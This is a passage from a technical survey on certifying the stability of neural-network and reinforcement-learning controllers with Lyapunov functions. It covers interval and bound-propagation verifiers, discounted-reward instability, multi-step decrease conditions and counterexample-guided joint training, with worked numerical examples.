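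Rychlik's computer proof is meant to show that the false orbit also attracts every starting point in a square around (1, 1). The program covers the square with small boxes, follows up to 9,752 of them at once, and reports that all are captured after seven steps. But the printed code counts a box as captured when its midpoint is within 1.3 of one of the orbit's four points, while the theorem requires a radius of 0.1. On the axis, the larger regions merge into one interval from about 2.7 to 8.5, which includes the point 8.31, which g sends directly to the origin. The printed code therefore does not prove the theorem about the square. The evidence for the false attractor itself comes from the multipliers and doesn't depend on this program.

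In this example, the origin becomes stable again once h is below 2/30, about 0.067. But staying below such a limit is not always enough. According to *Nonlinear Behaviour of Time-Stepping Algorithms for Initial Value Problems*, some methods produce false solutions even at step sizes where the linear analysis predicts stability. More accurate rules can also fail. In *On unconventional discretisations* (2026), as a parameter increases, a Runge–Kutta scheme applied to the logistic growth equation produces false fixed points, then an oscillation between two values, and finally what looks like chaos.

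One can test whether the integrator created an orbit by shortening the physics step while keeping the controller's update interval fixed. If the orbit disappears, the integrator probably created it. An orbit caused by the controller's slow updates should remain, and a real machine with the same update interval could have it too. The Landajuela rotation persists at small time steps under both Euler rules, so the integrator probably did not create it.

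A proof can also address the differential equation directly. *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this for the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on an earlier state. The unknowns are the frequency and Fourier coefficients of the orbit, so there is no time step. The candidate orbit came from a learned model of the system and was accurate enough for the proof to succeed without Newton correction in the original equation.

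## Proving convergence from a region with a Lyapunov function

A convergence proof must cover every state in a region, whereas a proof that a bad orbit exists concerns only a handful of states. It requires a Lyapunov function V that decreases at every step from every state in the region except the target.

### The condition on a box

Most verifiers work on a box B, a closed range of values for each state variable. Write x⁺ for the next state f(x, π(x)). Let V be continuous on B, zero at the target x* and positive everywhere else. Choose a level ρ > 0 and a rate κ between 0 and 1. The standard condition in discrete time is that for every x in B,

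if V(x) < ρ, then x⁺ is in B and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) certifies the region S, the sublevel set of states in B with V(x) < ρ.

S is forward invariant. If x is in S, the condition puts x⁺ in B, and V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so x⁺ is in S too.

S also lies in the region of attraction. Applying the condition k times gives

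V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)^k V(x_0)

so V tends to zero. To turn this into a statement about the state, take any ε > 0 and let m be the smallest value of V on the part of B at least ε from the target. This minimum exists and is positive, because V is continuous and B is closed and bounded. Once V drops below m, the state is within ε of the target, and it stays there because V never rises again. This works for every ε, so the trajectory converges. If x* is inside B and not on its edge, the target is Lyapunov stable as well, since a start with V below both m and ρ never gets ε away.

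The requirement that x⁺ stays in B is needed because a discrete step could otherwise jump over the edge of the box to a place where V is low but the conditions haven't been checked. A continuous-time trajectory has to cross the edge first, so *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) requires only that V' < 0 on a closed and bounded sublevel set inside the domain, except at the target.

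Earlier methods checked that V falls everywhere in B and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside B. This is stricter than necessary, because V has to fall even at states from which the trajectory may never converge. It can also certify a smaller region than it could. Yang and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 0.9x in the plane, with V = ‖x‖² and B the square from −1 to 1 in each variable. Every state in the square moves straight towards the origin, so their new condition, with a level ρ above 2, certifies the whole square, which has area 4. The older method certifies only the disk of radius 1, which has area 3.14. For a six-variable quadrotor, a gradient-based search kept finding violations of the older condition throughout training, and Yang and colleagues obtained a certificate only with the new one.

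### What the certificate rules out

Suppose a periodic orbit of n steps passes through a state x in S other than the target. After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^n V(x), which is less than V(x). But the orbit has returned to x, so V must equal V(x). This is a contradiction, so the target is the only equilibrium or periodic orbit that intersects S.

Conversely, for a given closed loop, one proven bad orbit rules out every certificate whose region contains any of the orbit's states, whatever V is. For the Landajuela formula under explicit Euler with a time step of 0.05, no certified region can include any of the 28 states of the proven rotation, or any start that leads into it. An engineer who knows about the orbit can shrink the region before attempting an impossible proof. A certificate under semi-implicit Euler could still include those states.

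A check that leaves out a ball of radius at most ε around the target still rules out every persistent periodic orbit through the region. Such an orbit never enters the ball, so V would have to fall at every step, which is impossible because V must return to its starting value after each period.

### Turning the decay rate into a time limit

The rate κ also limits how long a persistent solution can last. With κ = 0.01, V drops from 1 to 0.01 within 459 steps, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. This takes 23 seconds at the pendulum's time step of 0.05 seconds. A standard episode has only 200 steps, over which the certificate guarantees a drop to 0.13. To guarantee a hundredfold drop within the episode, κ must be at least 0.0228.

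The limit depends on how V relates to ε, because V is not itself a distance. If V = ‖x − x*‖², a hundredfold drop in V is only a tenfold drop in distance. Going from a distance of 1 to 0.01 may then take 917 steps, or 46 seconds.

A larger κ gives a shorter time limit but a smaller certified region. Trajectories that start near the edge of the region of attraction can take arbitrarily long to converge, so with a fixed κ and a bounded V, the certified region always excludes some states near that edge. Requiring V to fall at every step also shrinks the certified region. Multi-step conditions, covered in the next section, relax this requirement.

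### An example in one variable

Consider the closed loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(0.7x, ±0.1)

where the clip keeps the control between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control, the state grows by 20 percent per step. For |x| up to 1/7 the clip is inactive, and the state halves at every step. For larger positive x, x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.1, which is smaller than x only if x < 0.5. At x = 0.5 the state stays put, and beyond that it runs away. The same holds on the negative side, so the true region of attraction is |x| < 0.5.

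The Lyapunov function V = x² proves convergence from nearly all of this region. With κ = 0.1 it certifies |x| up to 0.398, and with κ = 0.01 up to 0.488. From x = 0.4877, the certificate for the larger region guarantees that the state comes within 0.01 of zero in at most 774 steps, while the actual trajectory takes 23. The bound is very loose because the slowest state in the region sets κ, and the bound applies that rate to every step.

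A computer has to check the inequality on whole intervals of x. On [0.3, 0.4] the clip is fully active, so x⁺ is in [0.26, 0.38]. Naive interval arithmetic then gives

(x⁺)² − x² in [0.0676, 0.1444] − [0.09, 0.16] = [−0.0924, 0.0544]

The upper end is positive, so the check fails, even though the true difference never exceeds −0.0156. This is the dependency problem again, because the calculation pairs the largest x⁺ with the smallest x. On the narrower interval [0.39, 0.40], the upper end is 0.1444 − 0.1521 = −0.0077, so the check succeeds.

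Factoring the difference as (x⁺ − x)(x⁺ + x) removes the need to split. On [0.3, 0.4], the factors simplify to 0.2x − 0.1 and 2.2x − 0.1, with ranges [−0.04, −0.02] and [0.56, 0.78], so their product is at most −0.0112. The simplification is also necessary, because subtracting the range of x from the range of x⁺ would give [−0.14, 0.08] for the first factor, and the check would fail again.

Naive intervals need at least 16 pieces to cover 1/7 to 0.48, and at least 33 to reach 0.499. These are few enough to check easily in one dimension, but if each of six state variables needed 16 pieces, the box would need almost 17 million. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval methods often give vacuous bounds on large domains, and tightens them by bounding higher derivatives.

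### How verifiers cover a region

No verifier can be fast on every problem unless P = NP. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, recall that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even if the controller is a single neuron. Checking a given candidate V is also hard in general. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere in a region. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always prove quickly that none exists. The available verifiers differ in which problems they can handle in practice.

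**Satisfiability solvers** search for a counterexample. The engineer gives the solver the negation of the condition, and if the solver shows that no state in the region satisfies it, the condition holds throughout the region. The solver Z3 can handle unbounded regions, but Hu and colleagues note that its guarantees cover only polynomial systems. For sines and tanh networks, they use an interval-based solver, which needs a bounded region.

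The best-known solver of this kind, dReal, cuts the region into ever smaller boxes. Its proofs are exact, but its counterexamples are correct only to within a tolerance δ. It can therefore report false violations near the target, where V barely falls. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos set δ to a millionth of their grid spacing and still had to leave out a ball of radius 0.0001, where they prove the decrease analytically. Solvers like dReal also slow down sharply as the formula grows. According to Yang and colleagues, methods based on these solvers had produced only simple controllers, mostly for systems with two state variables.

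**Mixed-integer programming** suits ReLU networks. Each unit gets a 0-or-1 variable that records which of its two linear pieces is active, and the solver searches the combinations, discarding whole groups at once. The description is exact if the plant and V are also piecewise linear. The example above becomes such a problem with V = |x| in place of x². However, the number of combinations can double with every unit, and a plant with sines or products needs a piecewise linear approximation. A sound proof must then allow for the approximation error, so the proof can fail even when the inequality is true, if it holds only by a small margin.

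**Semidefinite methods** search for V as well as checking it. They describe the closed loop with polynomial equations and inequalities, and look for a V whose decrease follows from these by algebra, typically by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Detailleur and colleagues describe a ReLU unit y = max(0, z) exactly by

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0

The tanh function has no exact polynomial description. A simple substitute is the pair of constraints −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and y(z − y) ≥ 0, but these also allow y = 0 for every z. V would then have to decrease even if every neuron's output were zero, so the method must fail when the plant is unstable and has no other feedback path, however good the controller is. Detailleur and colleagues address this with new activation functions that behave like tanh but have exact polynomial descriptions.

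Accounts differ on how well these methods scale. Detailleur and colleagues cite results on large networks. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, describe a related family of semidefinite methods as requiring heavy computation for networks with many neurons, being prone to numerical problems, and generally certifying conservative regions.

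**Bound propagation** replaces every operation in the calculation with a pair of linear bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does this. To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, α,β-CROWN works backwards from the output to the input to find one linear function that is nowhere above F on that box. The minimum of this function over the box takes one line to compute, and if it is positive, the proof for that box is complete.

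These bounds are tighter than plain intervals because they keep the dependence on x. On [0.3, 0.4] in the example, (x⁺)² is at most 0.768x − 0.1628, the line through its two end values, and x² is at least 0.7x − 0.1225, its tangent at the midpoint. The difference (x⁺)² − x² is therefore at most 0.068x − 0.0403, which is below −0.013 on the whole interval, so the check succeeds without splitting the interval.

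If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the box and tries again, which is called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) says this step restores completeness, because the linear bounds alone can fail to prove true properties. If F stays above zero by a fixed margin, the proof succeeds once the boxes are small enough. At the target the margin is zero, so splitting cannot complete the proof there. If the search reaches a time limit before it finishes, α,β-CROWN reports an inconclusive result.

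The basic template of Li and colleagues handles the target by adding a tolerance to the decrease condition, accepting V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. As long as trajectories stay in the box, this guarantees only that V falls to about 0.00001. For V = ‖x − x*‖², that is an ultimate bound of about 0.003 on the distance to x*, not asymptotic stability.

### Speed on the same certificates

Comparisons are most informative when two verifiers check the same V. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, compared α,β-CROWN with dReal, and Yang and colleagues compared it with the mixed-integer verifier of Wu and colleagues:

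| Closed loop | State variables | Other verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 2 | dReal, 1,045 s | 20 s |
| Planar cubic system | 2 | dReal, 346 s | 53 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | Mixed-integer, 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | Mixed-integer, 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Mixed-integer, 448 s | 129 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | Mixed-integer, 1,935 s | 217 s |

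Hardware explains part of the gap, because Liu ran dReal as 48 parallel jobs and α,β-CROWN on a high-end GPU. Start-up time dominates the pendulum result. For the aircraft, the mixed-integer code had skipped parts of the box, and Yang and colleagues skipped the same parts for a fair comparison, so neither time is for a complete proof. For barrier functions, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also reports large gains over dReal on identically trained tanh networks.

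Yang and colleagues find the largest level ρ by bisection, which multiplies these verification times because the whole verification is repeated for each trial level. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* avoids the repeats by adjusting the level during a single run whenever a counterexample is found.

The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. Yang and colleagues needed 1.1 hours for their six-variable quadrotor and 8.9 hours for an eight-variable version that relies on a distance sensor. Liu also trained a V for a ten-variable system but left it unproved. About 524,000 random states in its region all satisfied the decrease condition, so with 95 percent confidence, fewer than roughly 6 in a million states drawn from the same distribution would violate it.

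A GPU can quickly compute loose bounds for thousands of boxes. *GEAR* (2026), a solver for global optimization, uses looser bounds so that it can process larger batches. *Fit-LRP* (2026) instead does more computation on each box, optimizing the final linear bound exactly. This method needs far fewer boxes, and on a CPU it can beat GPU tools on the hardest cases.

Hyperlyve handles continuous-time systems with a ReLU network as V. Such a V is linear on each of many flat-sided regions, and Hyperlyve uses these regions, rather than boxes, as its main unit. Within each region the gradient ∇V is constant, so only the plant and controller make V' = ∇V · f curved. Hyperlyve lists all the regions and checks them in parallel. For a two-joint robot arm with four state variables, it verified a given V in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier both ran out of time after an hour. It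 leaves unchecked only a cube extending 0.000001 from the target in each direction, compared with roughly 0.0001 to 0.1 for the other tools compared.

Its theory has a gap concerning periodic orbits. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that checking the interior of each region is enough, because an orbit confined to the boundaries would have to turn sharp corners, which smooth dynamics do not allow. This is true in the plane but not with three or more state variables. A boundary can then be a flat face on which V is constant, and a smooth circular orbit can lie within that face even if V strictly decreases on both sides of it. The gap should not affect the program, because a negative upper bound on a closed region also covers its faces.

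### Why V exists and is still hard to find

Converse theorems guarantee, under mild assumptions, that a stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function. The construction is simple in discrete time. Follow the trajectory from x and add up the squared distances to the target:

V(x) = ‖x_0 − x*‖² + ‖x_1 − x*‖² + ‖x_2 − x*‖² + …

After one step, the sum loses its first term, so V falls by exactly ‖x − x*‖². In the one-variable example, V(0.3) is about 0.236, and V grows without limit as x approaches 0.5. If the trajectories converge fast enough near the target, the sum is finite exactly on the region of attraction.

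Liu does the same in continuous time by integrating along the trajectory, and calls the result a maximal Lyapunov function. Mapping its values into the range from 0 to 1 gives a function that reaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. Harting and colleagues trace this description to Zubov, whose equation such a function satisfies.

The construction is circular as a method of proof, because computing V(x) exactly means following the trajectory from every x forever, which the Lyapunov function was meant to avoid. Simulated sums can still serve as training data for a neural V, as a later section describes, but someone then has to verify the network.

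The theorems also leave the form of V open, so a search restricted to one family can fail on a stable system. Ahmadi, in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011), recalls a two-variable system he found with Krstic and Parrilo:

x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂

Every trajectory of the system converges to the origin, but no polynomial Lyapunov function V can prove this for the whole plane. A trajectory from (1, b) with b > 1 later passes through (e^(b−1)/b, 1), where V must be smaller than it was at the start. For b = 10, the later point is about (810, 1). As b increases, V(1, b) grows only like a power of b, while any polynomial V that keeps growing far from the origin grows exponentially at the later point. For large b, V would therefore be larger at the later point, which contradicts the requirement that it decrease. The non-polynomial function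 V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² does decrease along trajectories everywhere except at the origin.

Ahmadi conjectured that every globally stable homogeneous polynomial system, in which every term has the same degree, has a polynomial Lyapunov function. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) explains that if such a system has a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function, it also has one that sum-of-squares methods can certify. The degree required was already known to have no fixed limit, even for cubic systems in two variables. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (July 2026) refuted the conjecture with a cubic system in two variables that is globally stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

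Searching for a Lyapunov function only near the target does not always help. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives a polynomial system that has no analytic Lyapunov function even close to the origin, although a ratio of two polynomials proves that it is globally stable. Neural networks offer a wider family of candidate functions. Liu used a neural network as V to certify a region of attraction for the planar cubic system in the table of running times. That system is the 2026 counterexample with higher-order terms added.

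## Certifying a policy that is already trained

Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate for V along with the policy. Many algorithms train a second network to predict the total future cost from each state. This prediction, the value function, resembles the sum of future squared distances used to prove that a Lyapunov function exists. However, the value function may not be a Lyapunov function even if the closed loop is stable, and a policy with the best possible return may not be stable.

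### How an optimal policy can be unstable

Most reinforcement learning algorithms count later costs for less. If ℓ_k is the cost at step k (the reward with its sign reversed), the value function is

J(x_0) = ℓ_0 + γℓ_1 + γ²ℓ_2 + …

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, illustrate the effect with a one-variable plant from earlier work by Postoyan and colleagues:

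x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u²

Without control, the state doubles at every step. The lowest total cost has the form J = px², and minimizing over u gives

p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp)
u = −2γpx/(1 + γp)
x⁺ = 2x/(1 + γp)

The closed loop is stable exactly when γp > 1. At γp = 1 the first equation gives p = 3, so the optimal policy stabilizes the plant only if γ > 1/3.

With γ = 0.25, the optimal policy lets the state grow by 22 percent per step, at a total cost of 2.56x². The total cost would be 2.67x² if the policy held the state still with u = −x, and 5x² if it brought the state to zero in one step with u = −2x. Letting the state grow gives the lowest total cost because the discount shrinks later costs faster than they grow.

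Raising γ can also destabilize a plant. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example that is stable without control. The optimal controller leaves it stable for γ below 0.02, destabilizes it for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, and leaves it stable again above 0.12. For linear plants like this one, a γ close enough to 1 guarantees stability.

A typical discount factor such as 0.99 can be less safe than it looks because it applies at every step. If the controller acts every 0.002 seconds, the weight on future costs halves about every 0.14 seconds.

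Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy to press a peg against a surface at a given position with a given force. The stiffness and shape of the surface varied between episodes. The reward penalized abrupt changes of action, and the 8-second training episodes were about four times as long as the task needed. A simple linear feedback rule can do this task with no error, oscillation or drift.

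At intervals during training, Song and colleagues ran 8,000 test trajectories of 16 seconds each. They counted a trajectory as a failure if its average error over the last five steps exceeded 0.4. Most failures were oscillations, and many of the rest drifted away from the goal. At the last test, after 9,000 training episodes, less than half a percent of trajectories failed, so a test of 100 episodes would more likely than not have missed them all. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the failure rate rose from 0.06 percent at episode 5,000 to 0.85 percent at episode 9,000, while the learning curve stayed steady.

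Song and colleagues offer two explanations that do not involve the discount. One is that training rewards average performance over many plants, and a policy can stabilize one plant but not another. For example, u = 0.5x stabilizes x' = −x + u but not x' = −x + 20u. The other is that a policy can collect high rewards by holding the peg near the goal until the episode ends, even if the closed loop's true equilibrium is elsewhere.

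Adding a stability constraint derived from a model of the plant reduced the counted failures to zero. The experiment does not prove that the unconstrained policies were local optima, and Song and colleagues leave open how common the problem is.

### When the value function falls

By definition, J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x⁺), where ℓ is the cost of the current step. Rearranging gives

J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ]/γ

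With γ = 1, J falls at each step by the cost of that step, which makes it a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the value function of any deterministic policy is a Lyapunov function. With γ < 1, J falls only where ℓ > (1 − γ)J(x), so it rises where the present cost is low and the future cost is high.

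Gymnasium's pendulum has states where J rises even under the best possible policy. A rod at rest 30 degrees from upright has a cost of about 0.27 per step, so with γ = 0.99, J falls there only if it is below about 27. But the motor cannot hold the rod at that angle, so J includes the cost of falling and swinging back up, which is far more than 27. J therefore rises as the rod begins to fall.

In the two-variable example of de Brusse and colleagues, the closed loop is stable for every γ above 0.12, but J falls at every step only for γ of at least 0.97. To certify stability for the values in between, they add to J a quadratic term that may be positive or negative. For a linear plant, a suitable term exists exactly when the closed loop is stable. Searching for this term is equivalent to searching for any quadratic Lyapunov function, so J is only a starting point.

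Designers can also choose a reward that makes J fall. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the cost on a control Lyapunov function, which some available action can always decrease. Under its assumptions, the optimal discounted policy is locally exponentially stable. For a plant with noise, *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) shows that a large enough running cost makes J fall on average wherever J is large. This bounds the long-run average of J but does not guarantee that the state converges to a point.

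These results are about exact value functions of optimal policies. A trained value network is approximate, and its errors can hide the decrease near the target, where J falls very little at each step.

### A weighted average over several steps

Long and colleagues keep J as the starting point but relax the condition on V. They use a condition that Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard introduced for controllers that plan several steps ahead. Only the decrease requirement changes. For some number of steps M, there must be weights σ_i(x) ≥ 0, averaging at least 1, such that

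(1/M) [σ_1(x)V(x_1) + … + σ_M(x)V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every state x except the target, where x_1, …, x_M are the next M states. M = 1 with a weight of 1 gives the ordinary one-step condition.

The weighted average of V over the next M states is less than V(x), so at least one of those states must have a lower V than x. Repeating the argument from such a state gives a sequence of states, each at most M steps after the last, along which V decreases, although V may rise between them.

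For example, take the map

x⁺ = 2y, y⁺ = x/4

Both variables halve every two steps, so every trajectory converges to the origin. But V = x² + y² rises from 1 to 4 on the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then falls to 0.25 on the next. With M = 2 and weights of 0.1 and 1.9, the weighted average of V over the next two steps is 0.44 from (0, 1), and at most 0.44 times the current V from every other state. A better-shaped function, x² + 8y², halves at every step. The multi-step condition allows a V of the wrong shape, which helps when V comes from a value network.

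Long and colleagues compare how much of the range γ > 1/3 each method can certify for the example x⁺ = 2x + u. An earlier one-step test by Postoyan and colleagues, which adds a quadratic term to J, proves stability for γ > 0.809. Long and colleagues report a threshold of 0.623 with M = 2 and weights 1.54 and 0.46, and larger values of M bring it closer to 1/3.

The test gives a threshold of 0.809 instead of the exact 1/3 because of its approximations, not because it uses a one-step condition. J = px² falls at every step whenever the closed loop is stable, so checking J directly would give 1/3. The test replaces J with the larger undiscounted cost of 4.24x², ignores the u² part of the cost and drops a helpful factor of 1/γ. This leaves the condition 4.24(1 − γ)/γ < 1, or γ > 0.809.

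The theorem behind the 0.623 also has a sign error in one of its printed inequalities. As printed, the theorem would certify γ = 0.25, where the closed loop is unstable. The printed theorem therefore does not prove the reported numerical result of 0.623.

### What a million passing samples show

For policies that are already trained, Long and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and build V from its value function:

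V(x) = |J(x) − J(x*)| + |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + 0.01‖x − x*‖²

Here φ is a small neural network that corrects J, and the last term keeps V positive away from the target. Another network outputs the weights for each state. Training adjusts both networks until the weighted average is at most 0.98V(x) at the sampled states. This took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole.

The test on Gymnasium's pendulum used M = 15 and policies from three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for each policy. The test on a cart-pole swing-up task from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of standard test problems, used M = 20. The condition held at all 1,000,000 test states for the SAC and TD-MPC policies. This test excluded the PPO policy because it failed to stabilize the cart-pole from some starts.

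These samples do not prove that the condition holds everywhere. With 10,000 independent samples and no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the condition fails on less than about 0.03 percent of the pendulum's state space. It could still fail throughout a disc of radius 0.1, in radians and radians per second. A million samples reduce the limit to about three in a million, but in the cart-pole's four-dimensional state space, the condition could still fail throughout a box covering 4 percent of each variable's range.

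For the pendulum, the condition must fail somewhere. As explained earlier, every continuous policy on this task leaves an equilibrium within 23.6 degrees of straight down. A pendulum that starts there stays there for the next 15 steps, so the weighted average of V is at least V(x). No choice of V or weights can satisfy the condition at that state, and by continuity the condition with the bound 0.98V(x) also fails in a small area around it. This applies to both the PPO and SAC policies, since both are continuous networks. Long and colleagues describe the condition for their SAC policy as satisfied throughout the domain, but their 10,000 samples must have missed this area.

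The tests also exclude a ball around the target, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. The cart is supposed to be at the center of the track, but one that settled 0.4 units away with its pole upright would be inside the excluded ball.

Even a proof of this condition would only weakly limit how long V takes to fall. The condition guarantees that V drops by 2 percent within every 15 steps, so over a 200-step episode V might fall only to 77 percent of its starting value.

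### Regions with a formal proof

Long and colleagues did obtain formal proofs for controllers that they trained together with V, an approach covered in the next section. They fixed the weights in advance and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check every state in a box. The certified regions had these volumes:

| Closed loop | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
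| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubles from M = 1 to M = 3, while the other two grow by only about 10 percent. Each value of M has its own trained controller, and Long and colleagues searched for good weights when M was 2 or 3. The gains therefore reflect both the new condition and the change of controller.

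This pendulum is also much easier to control than Gymnasium's. Its motor can produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, compared with 0.4 times in Gymnasium, so it can lift the rod upright without first swinging it back and forth to build up energy. The formal proofs do not cover the swing-up policies in the sampled tests.

Larger values of M slow verification because the verifier has to bound V after several passes through the plant and the controller. According to Papernotes' online summary of *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, the pendulum's verification time rises from 11.7 to 39.2 seconds as M increases, and the quadrotor takes more than 5,600 seconds at M = 3. Long and colleagues say that formally verifying a policy together with a learned V and learned weights remains difficult with existing tools.

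### Trajectories that leave the certified region

The one-step condition makes the certified region S, where V(x) < ρ, forward invariant. Under the multi-step condition, a trajectory can leave S and come back. In the two-variable example, let S be the disc x² + y² < 1. A trajectory that starts at (0, 0.99), inside S, moves next to (1.98, 0). If there is a wall at x = 1.5, the trajectory hits it, even though S does not touch the wall and the certificate proves that every trajectory that starts in S converges.

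The weights limit how far a trajectory can stray. Since no single term can exceed the whole average, V(x_i) is less than MV(x)/σ_i. For the verified pendulum with M = 2, the first weight is 0.4, so V can rise to nearly five times its starting value. With M = 3, the first weight is 0.3 and the limit is ten times the starting value. If a weight is zero, the condition doesn't limit V at that step.

The verifier also checks that the next M states stay inside the box. At least one of them is back in S, so the same argument applies again from that state, and the trajectory never leaves the box. An engineer can therefore use the box to enforce a safety limit. For the pendulum, however, the box extends to 12 radians and 12 radians per second in each direction, and the largest certified region fills only 16 percent of it.

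If the weights are constant and average exactly 1, a forward invariant region is easy to recover. For M = 2, define

W(x) = V(x) + (σ_2/2)V(x⁺)

The change in W over one step equals the weighted average minus V(x), so W falls at every step. The states in the box with W(x) < ρ form a forward invariant set inside S. In the two-variable example, this set covers 44 percent of the area of S. Long and colleagues give a different formula that puts a smaller factor on V(x⁺), but the resulting function does not always fall. With a factor of 0.04, which their rule allows, the function rises from 1.16 to 4.01 on the step from (0, 1).

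Other methods also allow trajectories to leave the region and return. *Model-free Learning of Regions of Attraction via Recurrent Sets* (2022) replaces forward invariance with recurrence, which requires trajectories that leave a set to keep returning. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) extends this idea to Lyapunov functions and certifies regions from simulated trajectories. On one benchmark, it proved faster convergence than sum-of-squares methods did.

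A simulated trajectory can contribute to a proof if there is a limit on how quickly nearby trajectories separate. Suppose the equation of motion has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. The distance between two trajectories then grows by at most a factor of e^(Lt) in time t, so one simulation can cover a ball of starting states. In the paper's example with three coupled oscillators, L is about 13.33, so this factor is 28 after a quarter of a second. The balls may therefore have to be very small, and the number needed grows quickly with the number of state variables.

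## Training a controller together with its Lyapunov function

Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs only for controllers that they had trained together with V. When a state violates the decrease condition, a learner working with a finished policy can only reshape V. Joint training makes a proof easier because the learner can also change the controller so that the next state has a lower V.

### The learner and the verifier

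Most joint training uses a loop that researchers call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Search the box B for states that violate the decrease condition.
2. Add those states to a training set.
3. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations at all the states collected so far.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run a verifier on the whole box.

Some of the requirements can be built into the networks. Yang and colleagues shift the controller's output so that the action at the target is always the one that holds the system there. Their V is either a quadratic function or

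V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and the norm is a sum of absolute values. The first term is never negative and the second is positive everywhere except at the target, so V has the right sign whatever the weights are. Training then only has to make V decrease.

A single number measures the violation at a state x:

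g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + d(x⁺)}

Here d(x⁺) is the distance by which the next state overshoots the box. The condition from the earlier section holds on B exactly when g is at most zero throughout B.

The one-variable loop from that section, x⁺ = 1.2x − clip(0.7x, ±0.1), has a counterexample at x = 0.45 when V = x², κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25. The next state is 0.44, so V falls from 0.2025 to 0.1936. The condition requires it to fall to 0.1823, so g is about 0.011. The clip prevents a stronger push towards zero, but a steeper function such as V = x⁶ would satisfy the condition at this state. Lowering ρ below 0.2025 would also remove the violation, but only because x = 0.45 would no longer be in the region to be certified.

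Taken to the extreme, this last option makes the certificate nearly useless. If V is above ρ everywhere except in a tiny neighbourhood of the target, g is easy to keep below zero, but the proof covers only that neighbourhood. Training therefore needs a term that rewards a large region. Yang and colleagues pick states that the region should include and add a penalty when V exceeds ρ at any of them.

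### From solvers to gradient search

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used a satisfiability solver to find the counterexamples. Yang and colleagues report that it had trouble beyond two state variables. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, the code for one of the 2019 paper's examples, a path-tracking vehicle, forces the steering input to be zero at the target, but following a curved path takes a constant nonzero input. The target is therefore not an equilibrium, and the guarantee does not hold. The same paper reports this fault in controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released with a 2024 method. One of these controllers outputs 0.37 at a target where the correct action is zero.

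In 2021, Dai and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver instead, which could handle more state variables. In 2023, Wu and colleagues succeeded with the cart-pole, which has four state variables. They also reported success on a vertical take-off aircraft with six, but training for the aircraft failed once Yang and colleagues corrected an error in the code.

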